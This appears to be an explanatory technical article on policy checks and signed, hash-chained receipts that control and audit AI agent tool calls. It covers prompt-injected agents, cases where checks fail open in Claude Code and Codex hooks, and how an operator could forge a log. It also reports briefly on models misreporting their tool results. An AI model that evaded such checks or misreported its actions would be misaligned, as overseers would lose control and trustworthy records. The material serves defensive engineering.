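# Signed, hash-linked receipts and fail-closed policy checks for AI agent tool calls

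## What are these two controls, and where do they sit in an agent?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as reading and changing files, running commands, sending messages and querying a database. The model only produces text. To act on anything outside itself, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function, command or service. The agent runtime is the software that carries out the request and passes messages to the model. The operator is the party that runs the agent runtime and usually holds its logs and keys.

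Two controls can sit at the point where the request becomes an action. The first is a policy check, in which a program compares the call with written rules before the call runs and returns allow or deny. If the program cannot complete the comparison, the call does not run, which engineers call failing closed. The second is a receipt, a signed record of one proposed, decided or completed action. Each receipt or log entry also contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of the previous record, so that a later change to either record can be detected.

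Designers often combine the two controls. AEGIS, one of the systems in the overview *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), intercepts tool calls, holds the high-risk ones for human approval and records each decision in a signed, hash-linked trail. The overview also cites an audit of three agent frameworks, which all control which tools a model can use but don't inspect the values the model puts into a call by default. A model with a file-editing tool can therefore edit any file the tool can reach, unless the developer adds a check.

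Most of the writing on these controls for agents dates from 2026 and consists of preprints, individual proposals for internet standards, and software documentation. Few outsiders have tested the systems. The security theory they rely on is decades older and better established.

### The path of one tool call

Suppose a software contractor runs a coding agent on a customer's files to update the documentation. The contractor and customer have agreed that the agent may not touch the `billing` folder. Partway through the job, the model produces a tool call to change one line in `billing/rates.csv`.

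It hardly matters whether the model does so because it misread the task or because it came across a planted instruction. *Agenra* (2026), a preprint on an authorization system for agents, assumes an attacker who can place text in documents, messages or tool results and so influence the agent's calls, their arguments and their order. The system is meant to block calls that break the policy even when the agent proposes them deliberately. Telling the model to stay out of `billing` cannot do that, so the check has to sit outside the model.

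The request is a short piece of structured data containing the name of a tool and its arguments, here a file path and the new text. Agents often connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). A sample request on the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) contains the method `tools/call`, the tool's name, its arguments and some details about the software sending the request.

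What happens next varies between designs. *CATP* (Zhou, 2026), a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes one in detail. CATP attaches to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Before the runtime carries out the edit, it emits an event that describes the coming call. An adapter, the code that intercepts a runtime's tool calls, translates the event into a common form with the runtime's name, the tool's name and the structured input. The policy engine, the component that decides whether to allow the action, then loads the current policy and checks its rules in order until one matches. Here a rule against paths in `billing` matches, and the verdict is deny.

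Before CATP returns its verdict to the runtime, it writes the complete action to disk, then appends the decision to a log with a hash link to the previous entry, and makes sure that the disk has stored both. If the verdict is allow, the runtime passes the edit to the tool, the tool changes the file, and the result returns to the model as input for its next step. If it is deny, the edit never reaches the tool. In the design of *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), another preprint, the caller then receives a trace of the denial or a feedback message, so the agent can try something else.

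The log entry exists before the edit is made, but the signed receipt is created later, outside this path, and perhaps only when somebody wants one. A separate CATP command verifies the log, copies the contents of one entry into a receipt and signs it. The receipt then goes to a customer or auditor with an extract of the log, and they can check both without a connection to the operator's machine.

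### Hashes, signatures and keys

A hash function computes a short, fixed-length value from data of any length. CATP uses SHA-256, whose output is 256 bits long whether the input is a one-line edit or a whole log. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) requires that such a function *h* be easy to compute and that it be computationally infeasible to find two different inputs *x* and *x′* for which *h*(*x*) = *h*(*x′*).

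Someone who kept only the hash of a policy file can check months later whether a file matches the original character for character. The operator can share the hash without sharing the policy itself. A hash used this way is called a commitment, and CATP stores one for the policy and one for the action.

Anyone can compute a hash, though, so a hash alone doesn't show who made it. Identifying the maker requires a digital signature. The signer generates two mathematically related keys, keeps the private key secret, and can give the public key to anyone. The signer uses the private key to compute a tag for a particular message, and anyone with the public key can test whether the tag matches the message. The test fails if even one character has changed, and nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a tag that passes.

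A receipt can include a public key, but a forger can include one too, and the forged signature will then pass the test. Zhou therefore requires the verifier to obtain the key independently. Even then, a valid signature establishes only that someone with the private key signed these exact bytes, which may still describe something that never happened.

### The parts that have to work

The policy check descends from the reference monitor, which *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out for the United States Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Its existing defences kept outsiders out but could not stop a malicious user with legitimate access. The reference monitor checks every reference to a program, data or a device against a list of what the user may do. Nobody must be able to tamper with it, the system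 must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

Those conditions are hard to meet. Anderson applied them to a Honeywell machine of the day, whose hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory. For input and output, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off. The operating system could not count as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to test in full.

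Like Anderson's user, an agent has real permissions and may be given hostile instructions. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), also a preprint, applies the conditions to agents. Its monitor checks every tool call, uses no language model in the decision, and computes its answer from a single string of text, which keeps the monitor small enough to verify.

Three years after Anderson, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, turned the experience of the period into a list of design principles. One is complete mediation: the system checks every access to every object for authority. Another is fail-safe defaults, an idea they credit to E. Glaser, who also chaired the panel behind Anderson's report. Under it, access depends on a permission, and without one there is no access. Their argument is about mistakes. If a list of permissions has a gap, the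 system refuses something legitimate and somebody soon complains. If a list of prohibitions has a gap, the system lets something through and quite possibly nobody notices. In the contractor's case, a rule that the agent may edit only `docs` also protects the folder `invoices` that everyone forgot about; a rule against `billing` does not. (Today's name for this is default deny, and it is a separate choice from blocking when the check itself breaks.)

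The software around an agent's policy engine largely determines whether the policy check always runs and is safe from tampering. The table applies the trust assumptions Zhou states for CATP to the contractor's setup.

| Part | Who usually controls it | What a failure there does |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Its provider | Produces bad requests, which the check exists to catch |
| Agent runtime | Operator | Calls skip the check, or run in spite of a denial |
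| Adapter | Operator | The policy engine judges a different action from the one that runs |
| Policy engine and rules | Operator | Wrong verdicts, with receipts that look correct |
| Operating system | Operator | Any of the other failures on the operator's machine |
| Private signing key | Operator | Whoever has a copy can sign false receipts |
| Verifier's copy of the public key | Customer or auditor | Forged receipts pass as genuine |

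A policy check can fail even when every part works as designed. *Agenra* acknowledges that a monitor cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote. In its example, the policy requires the monitor to look up an address in a directory, but an attacker has already got into that directory, so the monitor follows its rule and approves the wrong address. The agent must also have no way to change the policy or issue its own approvals, which is easy to overlook when the agent's job is to edit files and the policy is a file.

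Nearly every row belongs to the operator. That is acceptable if a contractor wants protection from a wayward agent, but it is a problem if the contractor wants to convince somebody else.

### Stopping an action, and proving it afterwards

The policy check runs before the edit, and a denial leaves `rates.csv` unchanged. A bare allow or deny isn't kept after the runtime acts on it, so with only the check, the contractor would have an undamaged file but nothing to show a customer who doubted that the check had run. The receipt cannot affect the edit and is useful only to someone who looks later, so with only receipts, the contractor would have an accurate record of the damage.

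Saltzer and Schroeder had already considered whether a record could replace prevention. They compared it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet, which a thief can easily break into but not without leaving visible damage. They noted that computer systems rarely relied on this approach, because a clever attacker can undo the damage to a computer's data, including any stored record of the tampering. Hash links and signatures are meant to make it much harder to hide tampering this way.

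Suppose the edit went through, and weeks later the customer finds a changed rate and complains that the agreed rules forbade it. The contractor points to a line in the log: edit to `billing/rates.csv`, 14:02, allowed, under a policy that did not yet mention `billing`. That may be true, but the log is an ordinary text file on the contractor's own machine, and anyone who can edit it could have written the same line with any time and verdict they liked. The customer cannot tell an honest line from an invented one, and so has only the contractor's word that the policy allowed the edit.

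Companies that sell agents run into this during security reviews. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, a news report on an open-source logging package, describes a customer who asks what an agent did with the customer's data and gets the vendor's own account. The package's developer, Brian Kuan, told Help Net Security that asking prospects to trust a vendor's own logs "breaks the oldest rule in assurance". Kuan has an interest in saying so because he plans to fund the work with a hosted service that helps outsiders check such logs, but his objection still holds.

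A receipt strengthens the customer's position if the customer received it at the time. The contractor signed it and can disown it only by claiming that someone else had the private key. The receipt also contains a commitment to the policy behind the decision, so a different policy file produced later will not match. If the contractor keeps the receipts until a dispute starts, they are much weaker evidence, because the contractor can alter or drop an entry, recompute every later hash and sign the receipts again.

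Haber and Stornetta faced a similar problem. An inventor who wants to prove the date of an idea can keep a laboratory notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages and no blanks, and have a notary stamp it now and then. This works because tampering with paper tends to leave marks, but a digital file shows no such marks. A time-stamping service could sign each document's hash together with the date, but the dates would then depend on the honesty of the service, which might back-date a document.

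Their answer was to link the certificates. For the *n*-th request the service signs

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, idₙ, yₙ; Lₙ), where Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁)).

Here *t* is the time, *id* the client's number, *y* the hash of the client's document and *H* a hash function. *L* is the link, which contains the details of the previous request and a hash of that request's own link, so each link depends on all the earlier ones. The service cannot post-date a document, because the certificate would need details of requests that have not arrived. It cannot back-date one either, because the document's hash would have to appear in the certificates issued just after the false date, and other people already have those. Each client also learns the number of the next client, so a sceptic can ask that client for its certificate and continue down the line. Haber and Stornetta conceded that the service could still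 commit fraud by making a fake chain too long for even the most suspicious challenger to check in full.

Their scheme depended on clients keeping their certificates and producing them on request. An agent's log usually has no such clients. The operator writes every entry, computes every link and keeps the whole series, so the links constrain the operator only to the extent that someone else holds some of the records.

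## What does a receipt contain, and how does it reveal tampering?

These receipts have no agreed format. Most proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which produces many of the internet's technical standards. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) covers a policy engine's decisions, recording which tool the agent called, the verdict and the policy applied. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) covers any action an agent attempts, and lists seven other proposals for recording what agents do.

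Neither draft is an adopted standard. The IETF's website lists Farley's as an individual draft, so no IETF working group has adopted it. Drafts expire after at most six months unless their authors replace them, and the IETF asks people to cite them only as work in progress. The latest version of Farley's draft, version 03, is dated 29 August 2026. Sahu's draft, dated 16 August, is a first version. Farley and Sahu are each connected with software that uses their own format, and most of the working implementations they list are their own.

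### The fields

Suppose the contractor's agent tries to delete an old price list and the policy engine refuses. In Farley's format the content of the receipt could look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```
{
  "type": "protectmcp:decision",
  "tool_name": "delete_file",
  "decision": "deny",
  "reason": "policy_block",
  "payload_digest": { "hash": "5e1c...", "size": 34 },
  "policy_digest": "sha256:a8f3...",
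  "issued_at": "2026-10-05T14:02:11Z",
  "issuer_id": "sb:issuer:4Kpm...",
  "previousReceiptHash": "sha256:91d0..."
}
```

A separate block holds the signature and the identifier of the key. The table compares the two formats.

| Field | Purpose | Farley | Sahu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Identifies who made the call | Optional session identifier and trust level | Optional names of agent and user |
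| Tool | Identifies what the agent called | Required | Required, as the kind of action |
| Input and output hashes | Fix the data without copying it | Optional | No field of their own, but `params` can hold them |
| Decision | Records the verdict | Allow, deny, rate limit or require approval | Inside `params`, beside a success flag |
| Policy hash | Fixes the rules in force | Optional | No field of its own |
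| Time | Dates the record | Required | Required |
| Previous hash | Links the record to the one before | Optional | Required after the first receipt |
| Key identifier | Tells the verifier which public key to use | Short identifier | The whole public key |
| Signature | Ties the content to the key | Required | Required |

Much of this is optional, which matters to anyone offered "signed receipts" as a product feature. A decision receipt in Farley's format needs only a type, a time, an issuer, a tool name and a verdict. With just those fields, the contractor's receipt would record that the agent may not run `delete_file`, but not which file it tried to delete, which policy applied or what the agent had done before.

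The input hash can be added to a receipt as soon as the policy engine decides, but the output hash can be added only after the tool has run. In the preprint *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the runtime writes the receipt after the tool returns, so one receipt contains both hashes. Farley uses a second receipt for the result.

A policy often consists of several files, so Farley hashes each file separately, lists the names and hashes in order of name, and then hashes the list. If the files were simply joined and hashed, two files containing `ab` and `c` would give the same hash as two files containing `a` and `bc`. Older versions of Farley's software cut the policy hash down to 16 hexadecimal characters, or 64 bits, which is short enough for an operator to find two different policies with the same hash after a few billion attempts. The operator could then produce whichever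 policy helps their case in a later dispute.

In both formats, the time comes from the operator's own clock. Sahu warns verifiers not to rely on it if an adversary controls the machine. The agent's name is also only the signer's claim, unless the operator ties it to an outside identity system.

### Building a receipt

Both drafts write receipts in JSON, a common text notation for structured data. These two lines of JSON have the same meaning:

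```
{"tool":"delete_file","decision":"deny"}
{ "decision": "deny", "tool": "delete_file" }
```

The two lines are different bytes, however, so they have unrelated hashes, and a signature on one fails on the other. The signer and verifier therefore need to agree on a single byte encoding, called a canonical form. Farley uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (RFC 8785, from 2020), which sorts the names and removes the spaces, so both lines become `{"decision":"deny","tool":"delete_file"}`. Sahu keeps the main fields in a fixed, non-alphabetical order and sorts only the names inside `params`, because existing software already worked that way.

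The hash also covers a label for the type of record. Zhou's CATP puts a short fixed text, such as `catp:policy:v1` or `catp:action:v1`, in front of the canonical bytes before hashing them. Without these labels, a policy and an action consisting of the same bytes would have the same hash, and somebody could pass off a commitment to one as a commitment to the other.

The program then computes the hash of the record together with the hash of the one before it:

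cᵢ = SHA-256(label ∥ canonical(bodyᵢ, cᵢ₋₁))

Here *bodyᵢ* is the content of record *i*, cᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the previous record, and ∥ joins two strings end to end. As in Haber and Stornetta's scheme, a change to the first record changes every later hash. *Mandato* (2026), a preprint on signed mandates for agents, uses hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ rᵢ), where *rᵢ* is the record without its own hash. This puts the previous hash before the record instead of inside it, but the effect is the same.

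The first record has no predecessor, so Farley and Sahu both require the signer to leave out the field that links to one, because an empty value would produce different bytes.

The last step is to sign the receipt. Zhou, Farley and Sahu all use Ed25519, a widely used scheme with 64-byte signatures. CATP signs a receipt only on request, but in the two drafts the signer signs every receipt as it is made, and the signature covers the previous hash and everything else important in the receipt. Someone without the key therefore cannot change a link to point to a different record without invalidating a signature.

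### When two programs encode a record differently

If the signer and the verifier encode the same record differently, a genuine receipt fails verification. The verifier sees only that the signature is invalid, so it can't tell a software bug from a forgery.

Sahu names two likely causes. Programs differ in how they print numbers with a fractional part, so Sahu recommends plain text or whole numbers in a small unit, such as cents instead of dollars. Programs also differ in how they sort names that contain rare characters, such as most emoji. The opposite error is more dangerous, because a verifier that is more lenient than the signer may accept two different receipts as the same one.

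Farley's draft has itself been inconsistent about what gets signed. The April version required a signature over the canonical bytes in one passage and over a hash of those bytes in another. The June version fixed that but still contained two conflicting descriptions of which bytes to sign. Michael Msebenzi found the conflict by building a verifier independently and recomputing the results. Farley then checked the software in use and found two kinds of receipt in circulation. One keeps its content in a separate block, and the signature covers that block. The other, older kind has all its fields at the top level, and the signature covers everything except itself. A verifier that applies the wrong rule rejects a valid receipt.

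Programs also differed in whether the link covered the previous receipt's signature, and some hashed only the content. Farley's current rule requires the signer to hash the whole previous receipt, including its signature. Microsoft's *Offline-Verifiable Decision Receipts*, a tutorial for the company's agent governance toolkit, hashes only the content, although it cites Farley's draft as the basis for its receipt design.

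If an operator changes keys and signs old receipts again, links that cover only the content still match, so the chain doesn't show that the signatures were replaced. If the links also cover the signatures, the first replacement breaks the link that follows it. Signing again with the same key changes nothing in either case, because Ed25519 always produces the same signature from the same key and bytes.

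Sahu hashes the previous line of the log exactly as stored, including its signature. A verifier can then check the links without any canonical form, which removes one source of error. The link also covers extra fields that Sahu's signature leaves out, though nothing yet protects those fields in the newest receipt. But a program that saves the log with different spacing breaks the links, even if every word is the same.

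Two processes must not write to the same chain at once, because each would link its receipt to the same predecessor, and the verifier would report a broken chain even though nobody had tampered with it. Zhou therefore has concurrent processes take turns.

### Tampering with three receipts

Take three receipts from the contractor's log, where *H(R)* is the hash of a whole receipt, signature included:

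- R₁: read `docs/setup.md`, allow, no previous hash, signature
- R₂: delete `billing/old-rates.csv`, deny, H(R₁), signature
- R₃: send an e-mail to the customer, allow, H(R₂), signature

The verifier checks each signature with a public key from a trusted source. To check each link, it hashes the previous receipt and compares the result with the stored value.

Suppose someone without the signing key changes "deny" to "allow" in the delete receipt. The receipt's signature no longer verifies because the signed content has changed. The link in the e-mail receipt also fails because the delete receipt's hash has changed. Sahu's draft includes a similar test with real keys and hashes. Replacing the user name `alice` with `mallory` in the first of two receipts causes a signature failure on the first line and a broken link on the second.

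If the same person removes the delete receipt altogether, both remaining signatures are still valid, and only the link reveals the removal. The e-mail receipt contains H(R₂), but the receipt now before it is the read receipt, whose hash is H(R₁).

Now suppose they move the delete receipt after the e-mail receipt. All three signatures are still valid, but two links fail. The e-mail receipt contains the hash of the delete receipt but follows the read receipt, and the delete receipt contains the hash of the read receipt but follows the e-mail receipt.

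| What someone does | Signatures | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All valid | All match |
| Changes the delete receipt | Delete fails | E-mail fails |
| Removes the delete receipt | Remaining two valid | E-mail fails |
| Moves the delete receipt to the end | All valid | E-mail and delete fail |
| Rewrites the delete receipt and signs again, with the key | All valid | All match |

After removing the delete receipt, a forger can try to repair the link by writing H(R₁) into the e-mail receipt. The link then matches, but the signature on the e-mail receipt covers that field, so the signature fails. The same happens with any link the forger repairs, unless they have the key to sign the changed receipt again.

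So a log needs both. With signatures alone, anyone could remove or reorder receipts unnoticed, and with links alone, anyone could change a record and recompute all the hashes after it. (Even with both, removing only the newest receipt passes every check, because no later link refers to it.)

### When the tamperer has the key

In the last row of the table, the tamperer is the contractor. Suppose the contractor would rather the customer never learned that the agent had gone for the price list. The rewrite takes a few steps:

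1. Leave the receipt for the read as it is.
2. Write a new second receipt, R₂′, for an allowed read of `docs/index.md`. Give it the original time and the original link, H(R₁), and sign it.
3. Compute H(R₂′).
4. Copy the e-mail receipt, replace its link with H(R₂′), and sign the copy as R₃′.

The customer now receives R₁, R₂′ and R₃′. All three signatures are valid under the contractor's genuine public key. R₂′ contains the hash of R₁, and R₃′ contains the hash of R₂′, so both links match. The times are also in order, so the receipts pass every check even though the history they record never happened. Falsifying a longer log would only have required a new hash and signature for each later receipt.

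Sahu acknowledges that nothing in the draft detects tampering by someone with the signing key, who can invent events or re-sign an edited history from any point onward. The format is meant to stop attackers who have the records but cannot use the key, such as an outsider who gets into the log storage or an agent that can edit the log file.

A thief with a copy of the key can do the same. Farley treats every receipt signed with a stolen key as suspect and suggests that operators change keys and publish the dates when each key is valid. Those dates offer limited protection because the thief also chooses the time written in the receipt.

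The customer can detect the rewrite only with a record from before it. If the contractor had sent the original e-mail receipt, R₃, on the day, the customer would now hold both R₃ and R₃′. Both are validly signed receipts for the same e-mail, but their links differ. Unless there is an explanation such as a change of keys, an honest signer has no reason to produce both.

### Keyed hashes instead of signatures

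Some designs replace the digital signature with a keyed hash, usually HMAC. It computes a tag from the message *m* and a secret key *K*:

HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ∥ H((K ⊕ ipad) ∥ m))

*H* is an ordinary hash function such as SHA-256, *opad* and *ipad* are fixed public constants, and ⊕ is bitwise XOR. To check a tag, the verifier recomputes it with the same secret key and compares the two, so anyone who can verify a receipt can also forge one.

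With Ed25519 the two abilities are separate, because the customer's public key is useless for signing.

HMAC is good enough when no outsider has to check the receipts. Basu uses it to catch models that misreport their tool results, for example by claiming that a search found five e-mails when it found three. The runtime creates the receipt with a key the model never gets, and later compares the model's answer with the receipt.

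An HMAC would not be good enough for the customer with the changed rate. To check an HMAC receipt without the contractor's help, the customer needs the contractor's key. Once both have the key, either could have produced any receipt brought to a dispute, and a court or auditor cannot tell which of them did. If the contractor keeps the key and checks the receipt for the customer, the customer must again take the contractor's word.

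*aiAuthZ* (2026), a preprint on an authorization gateway for agents, uses HMAC for receipts in the form of QR codes. Each code contains identifiers, a hash of the content and the HMAC tag. In a test, 94% of the codes survived forwarding, screenshots and similar handling, and no forgeries made with a wrong key succeeded. HMAC is expected to prevent such forgeries, and the result does not show what somebody with the right key could do.

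A tag or signature also protects only the fields used to compute it. Basu writes that changing the result count in a receipt invalidates the tag, but the preprint's formula computes the HMAC from only the identifier, tool name, input hash, output hash and time. If the software follows that formula, someone with access to the stored receipts could change a count of three to five and the tag would still match. The change would be detected only if somebody still had the original output, checked it against the output hash and counted the results again.

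### Hashes of guessable values

Customers and auditors may receive a receipt and keep it for years, so both drafts advise against putting prompts, messages or personal data in it. Where the receipt has to commit to such content, Sahu recommends using a hash instead. That works for a long document, which nobody can guess, but someone could guess a short or predictable value and check it against the hash.

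If an agent sends a text message and the receipt contains the SHA-256 hash of the recipient's phone number, anyone with the receipt can find the number by hashing phone numbers until one matches, even though the hash can't be reversed. There are ten billion ten-digit numbers, so a computer that hashes a billion a second can try them all in ten seconds. Guessing also works for dates of birth, amounts of money and e-mail addresses from a known list. Equal values also have equal hashes, so a reader can tell that two receipts concern the same person without guessing.

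An attacker could also guess the data behind Farley's optional input hash. The field contains a plain SHA-256 hash and the length of the data, which narrows the guesses. It may also include the first 256 characters of the data as a preview. For a text message, the preview could reveal the phone number and the whole message, even though the same draft forbids raw tool arguments in receipts. An operator who uses the field would be wise to leave out the preview. Adding a label like Zhou's doesn't prevent guessing, because the label is public and an attacker can include it in each guess.

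The usual remedy is a salt, a random value hashed together with the data. An attacker who doesn't know the salt has to guess it along with the phone number. Farley requires a salt of at least 16 random bytes, which has at least 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to try.

Farley builds an optional method of selective disclosure on top of this. With it, an operator can reveal one field of a receipt and keep the others hidden. Suppose the hidden fields are `body`, `customer`, `phone` and `sender`. The operator picks a separate salt for each and computes

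hⱼ = SHA-256(0 ∥ canonical(nameⱼ, saltⱼ, valueⱼ))

and then combines the four hashes, in order of name, into one:

root = SHA-256(1 ∥ SHA-256(1 ∥ h₁ ∥ h₂) ∥ SHA-256(1 ∥ h₃ ∥ h₄))

The 0 and the 1 are single bytes that distinguish hashes of fields from hashes of pairs, much as labels distinguish policies from actions. This arrangement of hashes is a Merkle tree, and only its root goes into the signed receipt.

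If an auditor later needs the phone number, the operator hands over the field's name, the number and its salt. The auditor also gets *h₄* and the combined hash of *h₁* and *h₂*. The auditor uses these to compute *h₃*, then the combined hash of *h₃* and *h₄*, then the root, and compares the result with the root in the receipt. If they match, the number is the one the operator committed to when signing. The operator cannot present the sender's number as the recipient's, because the field's name is hashed together with the number.

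The auditor learns nothing useful about the other three fields because their salts stay secret. Each field needs its own salt because, if the whole receipt shared one, revealing the phone number and its salt would also let the auditor start guessing the customer's name.

The operator has to store the salts safely, because without a field's salt, even an honest operator can't prove what the field contained. Deleting a salt can be useful, though, when a customer asks for personal data to be erased. If the operator deletes the value and every copy of its salt, the hash left in the receipt can't be used to guess the value, but the signature and links still verify.

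*Mandato* also replaces sensitive arguments with hashes so that the operator needn't keep personal data in bulk, and connects this with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. *aiAuthZ* instead stores the data encrypted and clears it after a set period, but keeps the rows of the log, so the chain remains intact.

An operator can hide most fields this way, but Sahu forbids hiding the links by any such method, because a verifier who can't read the previous hash has nothing to compare.

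## What should happen when the policy check itself fails?

A rule protects the `billing` folder only while the policy check works. The policy file may contain a typing error, the disk may fill up, or the policy engine may crash before it returns a verdict. Engineers usually want the check to fail closed then, but they often use that term for four different situations, and a system needs a default for each. Zhou's CATP does not handle all four the same way.

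| Situation | Example | What CATP does |
|---|---|---|
| The check hits an error | The policy file has no rules in it | Blocks the call |
| No rule matches | The policy covers only `billing`, and the agent sends an e-mail | Allows the call |
| There is no policy | Somebody renamed the policy file | Stays inactive, so the call goes ahead |
| The runtime gets no answer | The policy engine crashed | Nothing, so the runtime's own default applies |

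Zhou calls CATP fail-closed, but this is accurate only for errors that occur once a policy is in place. If a contractor's only rule blocks `billing`, the agent could still delete the whole `docs` folder. If the policy file went missing, the agent could also edit the rates, and nothing would report an error. In one of Zhou's tests, CATP allows a malformed request on a machine with no policy, although it blocks malformed requests when a policy exists.

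There is a case for letting the program stay inactive when it finds no policy, because many projects never had one and users would soon uninstall a program that blocked every call. But the program can't distinguish a project that never had a policy from one that lost it. An operator who depends on the check therefore needs a separate setting that makes a policy compulsory and that the agent can't change.

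### A bad request, a bad policy or missing data

Errors can arise at each step of the check, starting with the request. CATP blocks a request that isn't valid JSON, has an empty tool name, or supplies the tool's input as a list instead of named fields. Because the adapter can't translate such a request into an action, CATP has nothing to record, and the block leaves no entry in the log. A customer who reads the log later will not see those attempts. (A well-formed request may also lack the field that a rule looks for. That causes no error, so the rule just doesn't match.)

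If the policy file lacks a version number or rules, CATP blocks every call until somebody repairs it. That is a nuisance, but the contractor will notice the problem within minutes.

An outdated policy is harder to catch because the file is still valid. Suppose the check approves an edit at 14:00, the contractor adds the rule against `billing` at 14:01, and the edit runs at 14:02. In the preprint *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) address this by attaching two version numbers to each approval, one for the policy and one for the data used in the decision. Just before the action takes effect, their system compares those numbers with the current ones. If either has changed, the verdict becomes "reauthorize" and the action waits for a new check, even if the new policy is no stricter. This still depends on a trustworthy source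 for the current version numbers. A laptop that has been offline for a month would compare an old policy with itself and detect no change.

Some rules also need facts that aren't in the tool call. For example, a rule might forbid a refund if the shop has already refunded the order. If the order's refund status is missing and the program treats a missing value as "no", the rule doesn't apply and the refund goes out, even though the shop may have already refunded the order.

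LeanGuard is built to prevent this. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, a preprint, describe it as a check on tool calls with policies written in Lean, a language in which programmers can also prove statements about their programs. It allows a call under this condition:

allow ⇔ (p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ …) ∧ (r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ …) ∧ ¬(f₁ ∨ f₂ ∨ …) ∧ ErrorFree

Each *p* is a permit, each *r* a requirement, and each *f* a prohibition that applies to the call. At least one permit and every requirement must hold, and no prohibition may hold. *ErrorFree* means that the program evaluated every relevant part of the policy without an error, so a missing refund status blocks the refund even if the rules would otherwise have allowed it.

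The formula also shows that default deny and failing closed are separate choices. Requiring a permit produces default deny, and requiring *ErrorFree* makes the check fail closed on errors. CATP in effect has only the *ErrorFree* requirement. Sankar and colleagues proved that LeanGuard's decisions match the formal meaning of its policies for every possible history of calls. The proof assumes that a trusted adapter reports the facts correctly.

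A policy check can fail because the history of earlier calls is missing. Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent that repairs a failed software release. The agent may select a version that nobody has reviewed, and it may direct customers to the selected version, but it may not do both without a review in between. Each call is permitted on its own, so a check without the history can't distinguish a safe sequence from a forbidden one and has to block the call.

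Zhu and Wang's checker has a further verdict, "indeterminate", for questions that fall outside what it can analyse or would take too much computation. The action stays blocked, as it does after "deny", but the operator's next step is different. After "deny", trying again is pointless because a rule forbids the action. After "reauthorize", a new check against current data may succeed. "Indeterminate" calls for more evidence or a person's judgement. If the log recorded all three as "deny", the operator couldn't tell how often the rules had worked and how often the check had failed.

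### When the runtime gets no answer

A policy engine can return "block" when it detects an error, but it can't return anything after it has crashed, so the runtime needs a rule for what to do when it gets no answer. Claude Code and Codex both connect outside checks through hooks, which are commands the runtime starts at set moments, such as just before a tool call. The runtime passes the call to the hook and reads the hook's output and its exit code, a number every program returns when it ends. By convention, 0 means success and any other number means failure, and a program that crashes usually returns 1.

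A programmer might expect a crashed check to block the call. By default it doesn't, in either runtime.

| What the hook does before a tool call | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Exits with 2 and gives a reason | Blocks | Blocks |
| Exits with 0 and no output | Continues | Continues |
| Exits with 1 and no output | Shows an error and continues | Logs an error and continues |
| Exceeds its time limit | Discards any output and continues | Logs an error and continues |
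| Exits with 0 but returns output the runtime can't use | Shows an error and continues | Reports an error and continues |

The Claude Code column follows Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, which warns developers about this more than once. A mistyped path has the same effect as a crash because the hook never starts. Commands time out after 600 seconds by default, so a hook that hangs can delay the agent for ten minutes and then fail to stop the call.

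"Continues" means that the call goes on to Claude Code's ordinary permission settings, which may prompt the user before the edit runs. A contractor at the keyboard could then refuse, unless they had told Claude Code to accept all file edits. A rule in those settings that denies access to `billing` would still apply, and Anthropic recommends such rules over hooks for a firm allow or deny.

Since version 2.1.295, Claude Code has let developers set `onFailure` to `"block"`, which blocks the call when a command or web hook crashes, times out or can't start. Zhou tested CATP with version 2.1.159, which didn't have the option. CATP fails closed on errors it catches itself by returning 2, but if something had killed it in the middle of a check, the call would probably have continued, because Claude Code failed open.

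According to OpenAI's *Hooks* documentation for Codex, as of May 2026, a hook could block a call, but it could not hand the decision to a person by returning `"ask"`, which was unsupported. If a hook returned it, Codex marked the hook as failed and continued the call, so a hook meant to require human approval did not stop the call. Codex also skips a hook whose definition has changed until the user reviews it. This stops a malicious project from slipping in commands, but it also means that when a user corrects a hook's definition, the check doesn't run until they approve the new one. Hooks that an administrator manages centrally are exempt from this review.

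The Codex entries for exit code 1 and timeouts come from a third-party blog. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Hook Gotchas* that Codex treats exit code 1 as a broken hook, on the assumption that the user would prefer a working agent to a stuck one. That assumption is sensible for most hooks, which tidy up code or send notifications, but it is wrong for a policy check, and the runtime can't distinguish between the two when a hook crashes.

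A short wrapper can turn most of these failures into a block:

```
#!/bin/sh
timeout 20 check-policy || {
  echo "Blocked: denied, or the check failed" >&2
  exit 2
}
```

The script gives the policy program, here called `check-policy`, twenty seconds to finish. If the program runs out of time or returns anything except 0, the script exits with 2 and supplies a reason. The script can't help if the runtime fails to find it or something kills it, so a setting in the runtime is better where one exists.

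Even a correct denial can fail to reach the runtime. Zhou ran eight tests with the real Claude Code and Codex programs, using scripted tool calls, and each denial prevented the file operation or command. Zhou also tried a wrapper that captured CATP's output for logging and passed it on after CATP had finished. Codex reads the output while the hook is running, so it missed the late message and its handling of denials broke, even though the policy engine had reached the right verdict. A wrapper that forwarded each byte as it arrived fixed the problem.

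### Saving the record before giving permission

The last thing that can go wrong before the runtime gets its verdict is saving the record. If that fails, CATP blocks the call.

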